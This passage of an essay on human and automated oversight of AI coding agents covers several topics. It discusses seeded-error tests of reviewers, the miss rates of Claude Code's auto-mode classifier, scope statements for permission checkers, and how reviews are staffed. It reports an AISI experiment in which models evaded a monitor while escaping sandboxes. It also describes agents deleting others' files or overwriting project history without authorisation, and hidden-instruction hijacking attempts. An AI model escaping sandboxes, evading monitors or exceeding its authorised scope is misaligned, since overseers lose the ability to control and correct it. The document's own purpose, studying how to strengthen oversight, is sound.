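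Narrowing the range to about five points either way takes roughly 250 seeds. If one prompt in 50 is a seed, a contractor who clears 2,000 prompts a day sees 40 seeds and reaches 250 in about a week. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day sees one seed and would need a year of working days. Pooling a team's results makes more sense for developers, although pooled results can show only whether the team's review works, not which members review effectively. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommended pooling data and using a large, representative library of threats.

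The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, using 250 of them will give a precise estimate of the catch rate that is too high.

### Signs of nominal review

Employers can also look for signs that a review is nominal, meaning that it was recorded but nobody examined the item. Some signs are close to proof, such as a reviewer never opening the file or spending too little time to assess it, as when Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each medical claim. The absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that someone examined the item.

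Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the gap exaggerates how much longer careful checking takes. A slow decision can also mean that the reviewer was away from the task.

Participants who caught the defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. An employer who treated keystrokes as a sign of diligence would therefore rate the better reviewers as less diligent. Heart rate didn't distinguish good review from bad, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

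**Confidence.** Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

**Agreement between independent reviewers.** Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real errors and a second finds 16, including 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also caught 60% of all the errors, there were about 27, and both reviewers missed about three. This estimate needs no planted errors, but it assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an earlier study of rare targets in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually did too. *Graded prioritisation of targets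 in search* describes a laboratory mammogram study that did find fewer misses with two readers, so the overlap varies. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the calculation underestimates how many they missed.

**Later reviews of incidents** have the advantage of studying real errors rather than seeded ones, but they cover only errors that someone noticed. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. The comparison leaves out harm in unflagged sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work. The comparison also can't provide a catch rate, because it doesn't count the harmful actions that users stopped.

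### How testing changes the reviewer

Seeding errors makes them more common, and people search harder when they expect to find something. Chen and Howe added images to a simulated cancer-screening task, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers knew why the images were there. In the first of two experiments, they spent an average of 22.8 seconds before calling an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under the usual system of two readers per image. In the second, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they had mostly lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

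An employer may welcome that shift, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets fades over a few dozen images. The effect also may not extend to other kinds of error. In one experiment they cite, putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find the guns that appeared in 1%. Planting deletion commands may likewise not help reviewers notice data leaks.

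Reviewers also change how they work when they learn that they have missed errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the rise, but reviewers who are looking for traps are no longer working as they normally would.

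Once a score has consequences, people will also look for easier ways to raise it. Screeners already recognise some projected images because they look artificial, and they could end up looking for flaws in the picture rather than for weapons. If an employer publishes only catch rates, people who review agents can raise theirs by rejecting more of everything, so the employer has to publish false alarm rates too.

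Realistic, varied and unscheduled seeds limit these effects. Seeds copied from real sessions, with the same formatting and the same kind of explanation from the agent, give reviewers fewer clues, and random timing keeps reviewers from paying attention only on test days. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and they advise replacing the easiest ones when the average score approaches 90%. An employer can test for familiarity by comparing old seeds with new ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch 90% of last year's seeds but only 60% of the new ones, 60% is the better estimate of how often they catch real errors.

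An airport screener who flags a bag and learns that the suspicious item is not a test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A reviewer who questions a command could make the same mistake, so the software should not reveal whether the command was seeded as a test until the reviewer has made a final decision.

### Errors nobody has thought of

Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted deletions and uploads, and an agent then copies a private file by hiding a few characters of it in each of 200 ordinary log messages. Every message looks harmless, so the reviewer might approve them all. The 80% catch rate doesn't predict how well the reviewer would do here, and planting more deletions and uploads would only give a more precise catch rate for those two kinds of error.

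Outsiders can widen the range of seeded errors. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check, it never showed the company one set of attacks, so Anthropic couldn't prepare for them specifically. An employer could have outsiders write seeded errors for its human reviewers on the same terms. Outsiders will still miss errors they don't imagine, and past incidents won't cover everything that can go wrong with agents that keep gaining abilities.

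An employer will often first learn of a new kind of error from an incident. The employer can then search old approvals for the same pattern, check whether the reviewers opened those items, and plant variants of the error to test whether reviewers would recognise it now.

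## Oversight designs that do not assume diligence

When tests with planted harmful actions show that reviewers miss most of them, an employer can urge reviewers to concentrate or redesign the system to rely less on their concentration. A redesign can give reviewers fewer and more important decisions, have software check actions first, require people to commit to a judgement before they see advice, add a second reviewer, or change how the job is staffed. Researchers have tested some of these ideas much more than others, and seldom on people who supervise AI agents.

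### Fewer and larger decisions

A developer could approve a plan instead of every command, let the agent carry out the reversible steps in a sandbox, and answer a prompt only before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a database. For agents that operate websites and programs as a person would, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends showing the user a preview of the plan and asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

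Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. If the sandbox removes only prompts for actions that can do no harm inside it, catching one harmful action would take less than two hours of careful reading, down from 11 in the earlier example.

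A sandbox also protects people who read nothing, but only if someone has built it correctly. Anthropic writes in an account of how it contains its agents that it has put the most engineering effort into restricting what they can reach, and that many of the most surprising security failures also occurred in those restrictions. Each new capability has to be configured in the sandbox, and users turn off a sandbox that blocks their work. People can also be wrong about which actions are reversible. For example, version control can restore a file that the agent has overwritten only if someone had committed the file beforehand.

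*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through a plan, but planning did not help as much with stopping those actions once they were visible.

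Planning can reduce harm without making anyone a better reviewer. Suppose an agent attempts 20 problematic actions in 100 tasks and users stop 30% of them, so 14 go through. If planning halves the attempts and users still stop 30%, seven go through. An employer who tracked only the catch rate would miss this improvement. Chen and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. A plan approved in advance doesn't flag that moment when it arrives.

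Planning and confirmation do not ensure a correct result either. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, lets users edit the plan and asks them to approve irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for tasks that included working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. A later experiment compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the most errors with a list of what the task required and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. Each study had only 12 participants, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that a plan should state the requirements for the result as well as the steps.

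*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* concludes that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, which suggests that giving people fewer decisions could be a mistake. Its 16 participants took part in an agent's work step by step and detected errors that a review at the end would have missed. The conclusion may well be right for a short spreadsheet task with a researcher watching, but the study doesn't show how people would behave after an afternoon of such steps. A developer could get some of the benefit by joining in at the few points where the agent has to choose between different ways of doing the task.

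### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project without it, because developers can review those edits through version control. Narrow permission rules that the user has written still apply. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

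It works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
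|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool bearable to use but increases misses. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

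The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and it removes the tool output because hostile instructions usually arrive that way. A person at a permission prompt doesn't have this protection, and studies of physicians suggest that plausible justifications can be persuasive.

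When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a session that reaches the limit probably has something wrong with it. That should help the person who takes over, because people search harder for danger when it is more common.

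But that person may have been away from the work for hours. Anthropic says Claude runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A developer called back after that long has to work out what the agent was doing before they can judge the next command. And if the classifier wrongly allows an action, no prompt appears, so P(shown) for that action is zero.

### What the classifier caught

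Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), while human testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Its performance stayed level as sessions got longer. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so this test was easier than the 52 real cases. Auto mode would probably block less than 89% of the dangerous commands that an agent issues after misreading a vague request.

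Tests against outside attacks gave mixed evidence about how much the classifier contributes. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. An automated check made a clearer difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from about 19% to 6%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

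In Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions, serious unrequested harm turned up in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose the mode themselves. "Serious" meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and Anthropic advises people to review production work by hand. People working on production systems may therefore have been more likely both to choose manual approval and to suffer this kind of harm, regardless of how well either check worked.

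The flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose that equal numbers of sessions run in each mode and that 63 sessions in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions contain serious harm, even though the number of harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic does not report harmful sessions as a share of all sessions, and it used data only from accounts that had agreed to share it. The gap held at every level of severity, which is mildly reassuring, but a fair comparison would assign the mode at random.

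### Limits that nobody stated

An automated check can't enforce a limit it hasn't been given. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on deliberately vague requests. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes to delete someone else's files, and the checker approves.

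Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Stronger models therefore had little relevant information, and they did not reliably do better. The agents also behaved differently when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence stating the limits, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

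The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions and vary from run to run. The checker approved 13 of the actions when the agent first proposed them and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted them. The tasks come from a deliberately vague stress test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues also wrote the added sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user may forget a rule or state it wrongly.

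Even so, the result suggests that users could spend their effort better by stating limits at the start. The user is often the only one who knows whose files may be deleted, and permission prompts require them to apply that knowledge to every command. If they state the limit carefully once, the software can apply it to every command that follows. A team could put its usual limits in a standing policy, so that a tired developer doesn't have to remember them.

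### Agents that are harder to monitor

Automated checks also have to keep up with the agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

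In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

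These models were following an instruction to escape, and AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would evade a check. It is still relevant to auto mode, because Anthropic's classifier also judges actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which supports combining a monitor with a strong sandbox.

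A monitor could learn more by reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but that reasoning is becoming less informative too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. AISI estimates that these problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If a company's staff review only flagged sessions, a weaker monitor also reduces how many problems they can catch.

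### Judgement before advice

People who see a machine's answer first tend to lean towards it, so some designs make them think before they see it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 participants make decisions about meal ingredients with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

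Participants in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who saw the AI's advice with an ordinary explanation. They still accepted some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, though reviewers who don't enjoy it probably need the help more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing for AI agents and acknowledge that it conflicts with user satisfaction. Companies that sell agents have a reason to choose the version their customers prefer.

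*Who Goes First?* (2022) raises a more serious doubt about asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI support. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not take them longer, but it made them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

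Agarwal and colleagues offer a different reason to withhold the AI's view. In their fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI settle the statements it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate for those statements made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. If that holds for agents, hiding a monitor's opinion from the reviewer would keep the second judgement independent with little loss of accuracy. But people's contribution may be shrinking. The experiment used GPT-4o, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would barely outperform the AI alone.

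Cognitive forcing doesn't transfer directly to permission prompts, because nobody can form a view of a shell command before seeing it. But a developer can write down beforehand what the task should never involve, such as sending files to another server, and then compare the agent's requests with that. An automated check can use the same sentence. Asking for a written judgement at each of 50 prompts would be far more annoying, and people would soon paste in the same words every time.

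### Two reviewers

If two reviewers each catch 50% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

or 75%. If they miss exactly the same actions, they catch 50%, and the employer has paid twice for one review. If the second catches a quarter of what the first misses, they reach 62.5%.

In Anthropic's experiment, adding human review to auto mode's classifier would have raised the catch rate for planted commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands and allowed 116. Testers refused six of those it allowed, which would have brought the total stopped to 943. They refused only about 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with about 15% (137) of those it blocked, probably because some commands were hard for either to recognize as harmful. Reviewers who know the project might add more, since they could catch commands that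 conflict with something only they know.

A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. Some nurses, for example, have confirmed a colleague's high-risk drugs without looking. If each reviewer relies on the other to look closely and catches only 30% of problems, together they catch 51%, about what one attentive person catches alone. False alarms add up too. If either reviewer can block an action and each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones, together they may block up to 20%.

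The tests of paired reviewers come from visual search and mammography, where the benefit has varied, rather than from supervising agents. An employer can make the two judgements more independent by hiding each reviewer's answer from the other and giving them different evidence. For example, one could read the command while the other inspects the folder it would change. This takes longer than having both look briefly at the same prompt, so it makes sense mainly for irreversible actions that a sandbox and an automated check haven't already dealt with.

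### Volume, rotation and the power to stop

Sending a reviewer more actions to check can reduce the number of harmful ones they stop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as the load grows and found that results improved, then worsened, as the reviewer received more actions. In the table's invented example, ten harmful actions occur in a day and software sends the riskiest-looking actions to a reviewer.

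| Items sent | Harmful ones among them | Share the reviewer stops | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 300 | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 600 | 9 | 30% | 2.7 |

The best volume in this simulation is around 100 items. A cautious manager who orders the software to send 600 raises P(shown) from 60% to 90% but stops only slightly more than half as many harmful actions. An employer can't use the simulation to find its own reviewers' limit, because nobody has yet measured that curve on real people. Seeded tests at different workloads would be one way to find it.

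Mitchell and colleagues propose several other staffing measures, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They point out that some of these keep working when the reviewer's judgement is failing. A compulsory break starts on time whether or not the reviewer has noticed that they are tired. Their paper argues for the measures but doesn't test them, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect:

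| Measure | What it might improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Examining | Attention falls during long watches; Uber introduced compulsory breaks after the Tempe crash, but as a reform rather than an experiment |
| Limits on volume | Examining | Arithmetic and a simulation |
| Regular practice without AI | Recognising | Endoscopy studies disagree about whether skills decline; none tested practice as a remedy for reviewers |
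| Reviewers who don't benefit from approval | Stopping | An argument from incentives |
| Protected authority to stop | Stopping | A legal duty for platforms in the EU, without a measured effect on catch rates |

Some of these measures conflict. A reviewer who gains nothing from the agent's work has less reason to approve it without checking it properly, but usually also knows less about the task. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County made good decisions about when to override their algorithm because they knew the families' circumstances. An outside reviewer would need access to the files and to the person who set the task, and enough time to consult both. Rotation has a similar drawback, since someone who changes projects every week never learns a project's unwritten rules.

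Authority is the easiest of these to check, at least its technical part. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of approval steps that record a click but can't change the action that follows. It suggests tracing an action from approval to its lasting effect, to see whether a rejection blocks every route and whether a changed action needs a new approval. An employer could have a reviewer reject a harmless test command and see whether it runs anyway. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

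Testing whether reviewers feel free to use a control is harder than testing whether the control works. According to a Social Science Research Council primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, people can intervene usefully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small deviations grow. The primer treats oversight as more than the individual user's responsibility. A working reject button gives the reviewer control, but a contractor who has already been reprimanded for a delay may still not press it. The employer could let reviewers pause an agent for a set time without giving a reason, and leave those pauses out of their performance records.
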